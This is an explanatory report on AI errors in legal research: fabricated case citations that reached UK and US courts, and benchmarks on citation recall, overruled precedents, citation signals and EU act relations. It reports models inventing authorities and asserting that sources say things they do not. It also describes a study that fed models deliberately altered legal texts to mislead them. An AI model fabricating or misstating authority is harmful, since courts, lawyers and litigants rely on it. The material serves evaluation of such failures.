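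Counts of British cases with wrong citations depend heavily on the method. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries in late October, including suspected and disputed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. The two counts don't contradict each other, because they cover different places and periods and use different standards of proof.

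Lee provisionally attributes 64 percent of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often. Working that out would again require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

### A nonexistent case in a prosecutor's file

On 29 October 2026 the English High Court decided *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a challenge to the prosecution of a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. His lawyers had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, to review its decision to charge him. In April a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote a record of the decision. It referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal case. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.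 In October the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

The false citation was therefore in an internal document for more than five months before it reached a judge. Courts' rules on checking filings would not have caught it there.

The judgment doesn't mention AI or explain where the citation came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) cites the Guardian, which understood that an internet search had returned an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS said only that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have opened a chatbot, because the search engine supplied the AI answer.

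In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court had already told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before using it. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for information from an internet search. Searching such a database for *R v J* would have taken a minute or two.

The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record weren't in that case either, so by their account she had replaced a nonexistent case with a misgrounded citation.

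The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference to the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes their reasoning that the outcome depended on whether any of the propositions was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge. The case was fake, but the judges found nothing wrong with the law it was cited for. A failed search for a citation therefore doesn't prove that the legal statement is false, though the reader has no support for it yet.

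False citations can also spread from one document to the next. In an extradition appeal earlier in 2026, the CPS admitted that its grounds of opposition had cited two AI-invented authorities. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a junior barrister carried them over into a second document. Nobody identified them as false when the court, which already had the papers, considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The junior barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did.

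### A real case and a false principle

*Leiske v. Kidd*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, is a dispute over advancement, in which a company pays someone's legal costs while a case is in progress. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

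Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the lawyer's correction deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* (2002) for the principle that people who run a company almost always have financial interests in line with the company's. *Perconti* is a real Delaware case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

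Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can search an opinion for a quoted sentence and see that it is missing, but to reject a paraphrase, they have to read the opinion and judge whether its reasoning could support the claim. The lawyer insisted in a letter that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but *Perconti*, though real, did not support the lawyer's argument.

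The plaintiffs still won the disputed point because Will rejected the defendants' objections in February and dealt with the false citations separately. In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the search tool involved, Perplexity Enterprise, so inexperience doesn't explain the error. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had the job of checking the citations.

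Will had seen similar errors before. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that attributed a sentence about pausing discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerned an arrest warrant for contempt and did not contain the sentence. Will could not find the sentence in any other case.

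Specialist legal tools don't remove the problem. Demir mentions filings that came before a federal court in October 2026. The person who wrote them had relied on Westlaw's AI for statements of law and admitted not checking those statements.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers can calculate error rates in experiments because they know how many questions they asked. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues published an early test of general-purpose models on legal questions. The models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time, according to Demir. That figure is out of date, since newer models have replaced all the ones tested. It also measures answers to researchers' questions, so it can't be applied to court filings.

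A later study tracked citation errors across eight generations of ChatGPT models. According to Demir's summary, the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is out of date, so the finding doesn't establish how current models perform, but it is a good reason not to assume that each new model cites more reliably than the last.

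Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, built a much larger test from 1,000 US court opinions, with 23,646 items in five tasks. They tested 21 models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, none of which had access to search or a legal database.

| Task | Items | What the model had to do | Range of scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | Name the authorities a court cited on a legal question | 0–7 |
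| Citation completion | 4,899 | Name the remaining authorities after seeing some of them | 1–6 |
| Error detection | 5,474 | Find and correct wrong volume numbers, pages or reporters | 41–76 |
| Case matching | 1,997 | Identify a case from an anonymized description | 35–74 |
| Case verification | 6,377 | Judge whether a cited case is the right one, and replace it if not | 67–96 |

The first two tasks use a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list) with recall (the share of the court's list that the model found):

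F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a court cited ten cases and a model names five, one of which the court cited. Precision is 20 percent, recall is 10 percent, and the score is about 13 out of 100, nearly twice the best model's average of 6.8.

The task is harsher than real research because it gives a model no credit for naming a relevant case that the court did not cite. The low scores therefore show that the models could not reproduce a court's citations from memory, but not that over 90 percent of the citations were invented.

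Chen and colleagues also looked at failed answers, those that scored 40 or less in the two citation tasks and case matching, and calculated the share that named a specific authority instead of declining to. This "misleading answer rate" was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for GPT-5 mini. The name is a little unfair, since some of those answers may have contained real and useful cases. The instructions had also told the models to list citations directly, which did little to encourage them to decline.

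In a follow-up on the two citation tasks, Chen and colleagues told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain. The rate fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral-7B. The instruction did not make the answers more accurate, but it made two of the models decline more often, which would have spared a lawyer some false leads.

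Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at verifying citations than at producing them. Oddly, though, Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 96 on case verification, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. If most of the citations were correct, a model could score well by approving almost all of them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can check authority.

### After the case turns up

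An English judge, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use*, said parties must ensure the cases they cite are genuine and also "provide authority for the proposition advanced". Software can do much of the first check by looking up the citation, provided its database is complete.

Even this check has to compare the case name as well as the number. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026), an English judge found that the number given for a case called *C v C* appeared to belong to a different case, about disclosing documents in family proceedings. Software that looked up only the number would have found a real judgment and accepted the citation.

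*Perconti* is a real case, so an assistant could catch the error only by comparing the brief's claim with the opinion. It would also have to notice whether it was reading the court's ruling or, say, a summary of the losing side's argument.

A case can support a point without binding the judge. The Seventh Circuit's pickle case, for example, doesn't bind an Ohio court. Court filings contain this kind of error too. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances in one motion of lawyers citing authorities that did not support their claims, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. People made such mistakes long before generative AI, and Charlotin's database isn't designed to count those unrelated to AI.

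The case must also still be good law. A court overrules a decision in a later opinion and leaves the text of the old one unchanged, so reading the old opinion alone can't show whether it is still good law.

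## Recognising overruled and weakened precedents

To learn whether a case is still good law, a lawyer has to check how later courts have treated it. A higher court may reverse the decision on appeal in the same lawsuit, or a court may overrule it later in a different one. Often, though, later courts only weaken a precedent. A judge can criticize it, decline to extend it to a new situation, or distinguish it, which means explaining that it doesn't apply because the facts differ. Distinguishing a case leaves it binding on facts like its own.

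In *Solem v. Helm* (1983), the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test for whether a prison sentence is unconstitutionally disproportionate to the crime. Eight years later, in *Harmelin v. Michigan*, the Court narrowed *Solem* without overruling it. *δ-Stance* (Gupta, Rice and O'Connor, 2025), a study of how judges cite cases, describes *Solem* as being in "legal limbo". An assistant would be wrong to call *Solem* overruled, but citing it without *Harmelin* would make the test look more settled than it is.

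### Citators and citation signals

Lawyers usually check a case in a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing it and flags negative treatment. The main US citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read the later decisions, label how each one treated the case (such as "overruled by" or "criticized by") and add colored flags.

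Citators often disagree about whether a later case treated an earlier one negatively. The law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had marked negative treatment. All three did so in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent, according to beSpacific's *Is it a "Good" Case?*. Hellyer concluded that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using", a finding that Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a "Good" Case?*, called "stunning". The sample overstates how often citators disagree because it excludes pairs that none of them flagged.

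A correct flag can also mislead. A research guide from Vanderbilt University Library warns that the negative treatment may concern a different issue from the one the lawyer is citing the case for. The lawyer has to read the later decisions to find out.

Judges and lawyers put citation signals before a citation to show how the cited case relates to the statement they have just made. The *Bluebook*, the standard US citation manual, defines these signals. Gupta and colleagues used the definitions to order nine signals on a scale from −3 to +3, but chose the numbers themselves.

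| Signal | What the cited case does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *E.g.*, or no signal | Directly supports the statement | +3 |
| *Accord* | Agrees with a source the writer has already quoted or mentioned | +2.5 |
| *See* | Clearly supports the statement, but indirectly | +2 |
| *See also* | Supports it a little less directly | +1.5 |
| *Cf.* | Supports a different but analogous statement | +1 |
| *See generally* | Gives background | 0 |
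| *But cf.* | Supports something similar to the opposite | −1 |
| *But see* | Clearly supports the opposite, but indirectly | −2 |
| *Contra* | Directly states the opposite | −3 |

In *State v. Lenarz*, which concerned the government seeing confidential communications between a defendant and a lawyer, the Connecticut Supreme Court stated that if the communications don't contain trial strategy, the defendant must show that the intrusion caused harm. The court cited one case with "see" because the defendants there had failed to show that the government obtained their strategy. It cited another with "cf." because that case required proof of harm for a slightly different purpose, obtaining a remedy. It then cited *State v. Cory*, a 1963 Washington State decision, with "but see" because *Cory* lets a defendant establish a violation without showing harm.

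Courts in Washington could go on following *Cory* despite the "but see", because a Connecticut court can't overrule a Washington decision. A signal describes how a case bears on one particular argument, unlike a citator flag, which describes what has happened to the case since it was decided.

### Finding the overruled case

Some early tests used single sentences. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes the OVERRULE dataset, in which a model reads a sentence from a judicial opinion and decides whether that sentence changes prior law. Attorneys picked the positive examples by hand, and the negative examples are random. A model could therefore do well by recognizing typical phrases, without working out which case the court overruled.

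*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) provides a more realistic test. It uses 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each consisting of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. The models received the full text of each overruling decision (median length about 17,600 words), in which a majority of the Court had explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier case.

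The researchers set three tasks. In the first, the model had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the decision overruled a particular case, and the right answer was always "true". The third asked the same question with the two names swapped, so that the older case was supposed to have overruled the newer one, and the right answer was always "false". In the last two tasks, the model could also answer "unknown".

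| Model (2025) | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The high scores in the last column show little about legal reading, because the dates alone give the answer. Even so, models did not always take dates into account in the open-ended task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled a case from 1925. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion mentions but doesn't overrule, or gave only part of the answer. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and an answer naming only one counted as wrong.

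In the second task, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs, although it had named the right cases for 173 of the 236 when asked the open question. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it wrongly answered "false" 55 times. A wrong "false" is more dangerous for a lawyer, who would probably check after an "unknown" but might rely on an overruled precedent after a "false".

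Zhang and colleagues did not include pairs in which the later case merely discusses or distinguishes the earlier one, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 100 percent. The task therefore can't measure how often the models wrongly report that one case overruled another.

Some models also did worse on older decisions when they had to name the overruled case.

| Date of overruling decision | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
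|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% | 18% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% | 25% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from modern legal texts and struggle with old terminology and citation styles. This explanation fits GPT-5 much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop in the earliest period amounts to about two cases. The models may also have learned of some famous modern overrulings in training, in which case the modern scores overstate how well they read the opinions. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores show how models performed in 2025.

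### Labeling weaker kinds of treatment

Overruling is the clearest form of negative treatment. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could also recognize the weaker forms. The researchers started from Hellyer's annotations, left out pairs of opinions on which reasonable experts might disagree, and found the text of the later opinion for 239 of the rest. Each pair has one or more acceptable labels from a detailed list. The researchers also sorted the labels into five groups ranked by severity.

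| Group | Examples of detailed labels | Pairs | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled, reversed by, abrogation recognized by | 30 | 5 |
| Criticized or questioned | Criticized by, disagreed with by | 49 | 4 |
| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished by, not followed by, declined to extend by | 156 | 3 |
| Conflict noted | Disagreement recognized by | 16 | 2 |
| Neutral citation | Neutral | 10 | 1 |

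The group counts add up to more than 239 because some pairs have acceptable labels from two groups. A commercial citator had wrongly flagged the neutral pairs as negative.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the five groups, with 79.1 percent correct, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 percent. Gemini found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases. It also classified as neutral about ten cases that later courts had treated negatively.

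GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7 percent. It identified only two of the six cases labeled "overruled" and neither of the two labeled "reversed by". It also missed all nine labeled "questioned by", but that matters less because questioning a case is nearly the same as criticizing it in practice.

Some of the errors are debatable. An Illinois bankruptcy court refused to follow *In re Matthews*, a Ninth Circuit decision, and wrote that the *Matthews* rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model chose "criticized or questioned", while the answer key had "not followed". Both descriptions are reasonable, and the Illinois decision does not weaken *Matthews* within the Ninth Circuit. The model made a clearer error with *Kail v. Heckler*. A later court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail* too broadly, and the model mistook this for the court limiting *Kail*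 itself.

Demir and Canbaz state in one place that the models saw only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case, and in another that the models saw the whole opinion. If the models saw only the paragraphs, the test did not require them to find those paragraphs.

### Average Severity Error

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, although calling an overruled case neutral is far worse than confusing "criticized" with "distinguished". Demir and Canbaz therefore propose a second measure, the Average Severity Error. It uses the severity levels from 1 to 5, and their description amounts to this formula:

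Average Severity Error = (1 / N) × Σ |predicted severity − correct severity|

Here N is the number of citations, and the sum runs over all of them. A correct label adds nothing. Suppose two models each label ten citations and get eight right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| First mistake | Calls a criticized case distinguished (4 → 3) | Calls an overruled case neutral (5 → 1) |
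| Second mistake | Calls a distinguished case criticized (3 → 4) | Calls a reversed case neutral (5 → 1) |
| Total error | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Average Severity Error | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A lawyer using model A would get the tone of two later opinions slightly wrong, while one using model B might build an argument on two cases that are no longer good law.

Average Severity Error also changes the ranking in the real results. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the detailed labels (67.7 against 64.6 percent), but Gemini had the lower severity error (0.38 against 0.43). On the five groups, however, Gemini got 50 pairs wrong, and its average error of 0.39 works out at nearly two levels per mistake, so not all of these were near misses.

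The measure has its own weakness, because it gives the same four-point penalty for calling a valid case overruled as for calling an overruled case valid. The first error may deprive a lawyer of a useful authority, but the second can lose the argument in court. The ranking is also open to dispute. Demir and Canbaz put "distinguished" above "conflict noted", although a distinguished case may still be good law, while a conflict among courts can mean that the point is unsettled.

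### Judging how strongly a case supports an argument

Gupta and colleagues used judges' citation signals to test whether models can tell how a case bears on an argument. They collected about 2.27 million examples from US court opinions, each containing the passage before a citation, the judge's short summary of the cited case, and the signal. The model has to work out the signal from the passage and the summary. They tested models on 1,215 examples, divided equally among the nine signals.

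Without special training, GPT-4o was fairly good at telling support from opposition, with F1 scores of about 0.8 for recognizing support and 0.75 for recognizing opposition. But its average score fell to 0.20 when it had to choose the exact signal. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did about the same, scoring 0.20 and 0.21. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 14,283 of the examples, scored 0.40.

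Direction is easier partly because the wording often makes it clear. An argument that a defendant must show harm plainly conflicts with a summary saying that a defendant need not show harm. Intensity depends on how many steps of reasoning separate the case from the argument. To choose between "see" and "cf.", a model has to decide whether the case supports the same legal statement or only a similar one. The summaries average 24 words, which may not be enough to tell.

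Some signals also depend on more than how strongly a source supports the point. "Accord" is correct only if the writer has already referred to another source for the point, and "e.g." often introduces one example of a general pattern. The trained models improved most on "e.g.", possibly because phrases such as "a number of courts" make it easy to predict. Such phrases would help a model predict a judge's signal without understanding how strong the support is.

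Judges don't always use the signals as the *Bluebook* defines them, and the definitions have changed. The 1967 edition treated "see also" and "see generally" as equivalent, but "see also" now marks support and "see generally" marks background. The 1996 edition redefined "see" to mean direct support, and the next edition reversed the change. The trained Mistral model scored lower on opinions from the decades when the definitions were changing most. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore come from disagreement among the people who supplied the answers.

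Newer models still do poorly on signals. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on 108 questions that asked for the missing signal in an otherwise correct citation. They averaged 36.4 percent. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best with 50 percent, while Claude Opus 5 scored 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 32 percent, all in their standard modes without extended reasoning. Some answers had the right words but were marked wrong for their italics. Ignoring typeface raises the average to 47 percent and puts Kimi K3 first with 68 percent. Dahl and Martínez acknowledge that human writers sometimes disagree about signals too, so nobody should expect a score near 100 percent.

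### What the tests leave out

Both overruling tests give the model the later decision at the start. In practice, an assistant often starts with the old case and has to discover that a later one exists. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes automatic detection of overturned cases as an "active and unresolved research problem". The project team chose to search lawyers' earlier briefs and internal documents that include alerts about overturned cases, rather than all state and federal case law.

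Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) came closer to the real problem in *CaseFacts*. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 500 plain-language claims about Supreme Court law was supported, refuted or overruled. The model was right 60.0 percent of the time from memory and 57.4 percent with web search, though answering "supported" every time would have scored 56 percent. Only 43 of the claims were overruled, and the researchers do not report a separate score for them.

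Those 43 claims also show how hard it is to write an answer key. When people checked the claims, 74 percent of the overruled ones passed, compared with about 90 percent of the others. A language model proposed the overrulings, and Putta and colleagues then looked for a later case with an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". But those words describe what the Court did to the lower court's judgment, not to its own precedent. In *Payne*, the Court overruled two precedents while affirming the judgment below, so this filter could miss it. The researchers also could not label decisions that Congress had overridden by legislation.

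Word searches and citators can miss implicit overruling, in which a court adopts a rule incompatible with an older case without naming that case. Suppose the Supreme Court ruled, in a case from one circuit, that courts may not compare a worker's investment with the company's. Decisions from other circuits that depend on the comparison would lose much of their force, even if the opinion mentioned none of them. A search for "overruled" would find nothing, and a citator might not flag the decisions until another court pointed out the conflict.

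Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases to avoid disputes about the answers. The 239 pairs in Demir and Canbaz's test include one implied overruling, which a later court had already recognized. GPT-5-mini identified it but wrongly gave the same label to about four other cases. Assistants risk over-applying the idea of implied overruling, for example by concluding that every decision that relied on *Chevron* was overruled with it, when those decisions remain precedents.

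The tests also give little attention to cases that are good law only in part. A court may decide three issues in one opinion, and a later court may reject its answer to just one of them. Dahl and Martínez show how a model can lose this information. A Florida appeals court decided *Dunbar v. State* in 2010, and the state's supreme court reversed it "on other grounds" in 2012. One model left those three words out of the citation, which made it look as if the higher court had rejected the point a lawyer might be citing *Dunbar* for.

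An assistant can avoid this mistake only by checking which part of an opinion the later court rejected, and models are weak at such close reading. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real citations and tested whether models could tell if the cited text supported the statement. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when the citation led to an unrelated case. When it led to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions. GPT-5 often wrote that the page "expressly states" something that wasn't there. In a very small extra test on cases that later courts had distinguished or criticized, several models made the opposite mistake and rejected valid citations. A fuller test would pair each case with a specific point, for example by asking whether a lawyer can still cite *Dunbar* for an issue that the Florida Supreme Court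 did not reach.

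## Altered and repealed European Union law

Legislation can also lose its force in part. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, ask which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, just after a new European regulation had come into force. The new regulation replaced the rules on saithe but left herring under an earlier regulation. An assistant that reported only that the old rules had been replaced would be wrong about herring.

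The question is one of 1,127 in LEGAL-LINK-EU, a benchmark that tests whether models understand how one EU act affects another. The acts were also rewritten to test whether models would follow a false version.

### Seven relations between acts

The benchmark uses 880 pairs of documents from EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, which records how acts affect one another. The documents date from 1953 to 2025. There are 161 questions for each of seven relations between documents.

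| Relation | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Repeals | Whether a later act replaces an earlier one completely or only in part |
| Implicitly repeals | Whether a later act replaces an earlier one without announcing a repeal, for example by setting a new threshold |
| Rendered obsolete by | Whether an act still counts after the EU has formally removed it from the law in force |
| Extends validity | Whether an act was still in force on a given date because another act had prolonged it |
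| Extends application | Whether an extended scheme still applies, given its deadlines and end date |
| Completes | How a supplementary rule combines with a condition in the earlier act |
| Corrects | Which text counts after the EU has corrected a threshold or definition |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. To find a good prompt for it, the researchers used a program that repeatedly revised the wording while GPT-5 mini scored the resulting questions. The final prompt asked for a realistic scenario that tested a legal boundary, such as the last day of a deadline. It also banned phrases such as "as amended by", which would have revealed the relation.

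Three newer models then reviewed 100 of the questions. Molfetta and colleagues report how much reasoning the reviewers thought the questions needed, but not how often they agreed with the answer key. They describe no check by lawyers, which matters because machine-written legal questions are often flawed. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had another Gemini model write 697 questions about changes to German statutes, and a lawyer and two senior law students accepted only 312. Some rejected questions had answers with legal errors, and in others the change in the law did not affect the result.

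### No documents, true documents and altered documents

Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it received only the question and the four options. In the second, it also received the true text of both acts. In the third, it received versions that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. These rewrites could change dates, widen or narrow a rule's scope, change which provision took priority, or add distracting detail.

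In the fishing example, the altered regulation had "UNIFORM" in its title and, according to its text, replaced "all temporary arrangements". The herring provisions had moved elsewhere. The new regulation therefore seemed to cover both fish.

The prompt was the same for true and altered documents. It instructed the model to use the texts when they were relevant and reliable, but to watch for details that might be incomplete or misleading. Molfetta and colleagues ran a similar test with medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each test.

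| Model | Law: none | Law: true | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: true | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
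| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Most models scored below 25 percent on altered legal documents, about what random guessing would score, so the false texts led them to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 62.6 percent without documents to 13.4 percent with the altered ones, so it must have answered at least 49 percent of the questions correctly at first and then incorrectly with the altered documents.

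The scores with true documents are some evidence that the answer key is correct. GPT-OSS 120B chose the expected answer 92.5 percent of the time, even though it comes from OpenAI and a different developer made the model that wrote the questions.

The high scores without documents are surprising, since the prompt had asked for questions that nobody could answer without the texts. The acts may have been in the models' training data, or the options may reveal the answer. In a separate test using multiple-choice international law exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option 84 percent of the time without the question and 90 percent with it. If the options in LEGAL-LINK-EU are equally revealing, the 70.5 percent score overstates the model's knowledge of EU law.

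Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with implied repeals because they can't work out whether a provision remains in force, but their results don't support this. With true documents, six of the seven models scored at least as well on implied repeals as on explicit ones. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, got 92.5 percent of the implied repeals right and 88.8 percent of the explicit ones.

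### The Citation Sycophancy Index

Sycophancy in AI usually means telling users what they want to hear. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026), for example, measures whether a model changes a legal answer when someone disputes it without legal support. Molfetta and colleagues extend the term to trusting a false document. Their Citation Sycophancy Index (CSI) compares accuracy with true documents (KG) and accuracy with altered ones (KC):

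CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) / (1 − KC)

For GPT-OSS 120B, this gives:

CSI = 1 − (0.925 − 0.134) / (1 − 0.134) = 1 − 0.791 / 0.866 ≈ 0.087

Despite the metric's name, a low score means more deference to false documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47, which makes it look far more resistant to them than GPT-OSS 120B.

Much of that difference comes from errors the models make with true documents. The formula simplifies to (1 − KG) / (1 − KC), the error rate with true documents divided by the error rate with altered ones, so a model can raise its index by misreading true documents. Llama got 32 percent of the questions wrong with the true documents. If its error rate with the altered documents had matched that of GPT-OSS 120B, its index would still have been 0.37.

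Two companion indices use the same kind of ratio. The Grounding Inefficiency Index divides errors with true documents by errors without documents, and the Parametric Override Index divides errors without documents by errors with altered ones. The Citation Sycophancy Index is the product of the two, so it adds no new information. The plain accuracy scores are easier to interpret. A fourth index measures how much models rely on the answer options.

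### Law compared with medicine

True documents added 27 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's legal score and 30 to GPT-OSS 120B's, but less than three points to either model's medical score. The design of the tests explains part of this difference. The legal questions were written to require the documents, whereas the medical questions came from exams, and the models could already answer most of them without the documents. The medical passages were also machine-written, while the legal ones were real EU acts.

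Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false sources most in law. The two GPT-OSS models strongly support this, scoring over 50 percent with altered medical passages and under 14 percent with altered legal ones. Gemini showed a much smaller gap, and the other four models did worse in medicine. The alterations also rearranged the legal texts more than the medical ones.

There is still good reason to expect trouble in law. A false medical passage may conflict with facts about a disease that a model has learned from thousands of other texts. But the wording of an obscure fishing regulation may appear in very few texts, so the model has little to check an altered passage against, and changing one word can change the rule.

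### Whether larger models defer more

Molfetta and colleagues report that larger models defer more to false authority. They cite GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 13.4 percent on altered legal documents, and the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, which scored 20.3 percent. But those models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

Comparisons within a model family are fairer, and they don't support the claim. GPT-OSS 120B, which is about six times the size of GPT-OSS 20B, scored only 0.3 points lower, or about three questions. Qwen-3 8B scored 2.6 points higher than Qwen-3 4B. In medicine, the larger model in each family resisted altered passages better.

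The results track a model's reading ability somewhat more closely than its size, since a model that follows a text closely will also follow its false parts. The three models that did best with true documents had the three lowest scores with altered ones, and Llama, which did worst with true documents, was the hardest to mislead.

The paper also suggests that models trained to reason at length may be more likely to justify a false text than to question it. It can't show whether longer reasoning makes this worse, because the researchers ran the GPT-OSS models at low reasoning effort and limited Gemini's reasoning similarly. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested, so the scores don't show how current assistants would perform.

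### Whether a model could have noticed

One of the original acts required the European Commission to inform the Council when an amount reached 2,800 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro. The altered version changed the threshold to 2,900 million. The new number looks plausible, and a careful lawyer who had only that page would also give the "wrong" answer of 2,900 million.

Other alterations may have left clues, such as the misplaced herring provisions. The paper doesn't separate questions with a visible contradiction from those without one, so the scores don't show how often models missed a clue that was there. In a further test, the researchers altered only part of the text. With 20 percent altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36 percent, compared with 88 percent on the true documents, but the altered part may have contained the only passage relevant to the question.

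The prompt's warning was also hard to act on, because a model had to pick one of the four options even if it treated the documents as suspect. It could not request another copy or report that it was unable to verify the text.

Under those rules, trusting the documents was a reasonable policy. GPT-OSS 120B got 62.6 percent right from memory, 92.5 percent with true documents and 13.4 percent with altered ones. If it couldn't tell true documents from altered ones, ignoring them all would improve its accuracy only if more than about 38 percent were false. Few lawyers use a database with that many false documents. The test is therefore better evidence of the damage a corrupted source can do than that the models are gullible.

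### Genuine texts from the wrong date

Outdated texts are a more common danger than forged ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cited law that has since changed. It gave 13 open-weight models either the law in force on the date of the decision or the current text. When a section had been amended, using the current text instead of the earlier one lowered the average score by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The loss was 0.45 where the amendment had changed the rule and zero where it had changed only the wording. Where the section no longer existed, the loss was 0.79.

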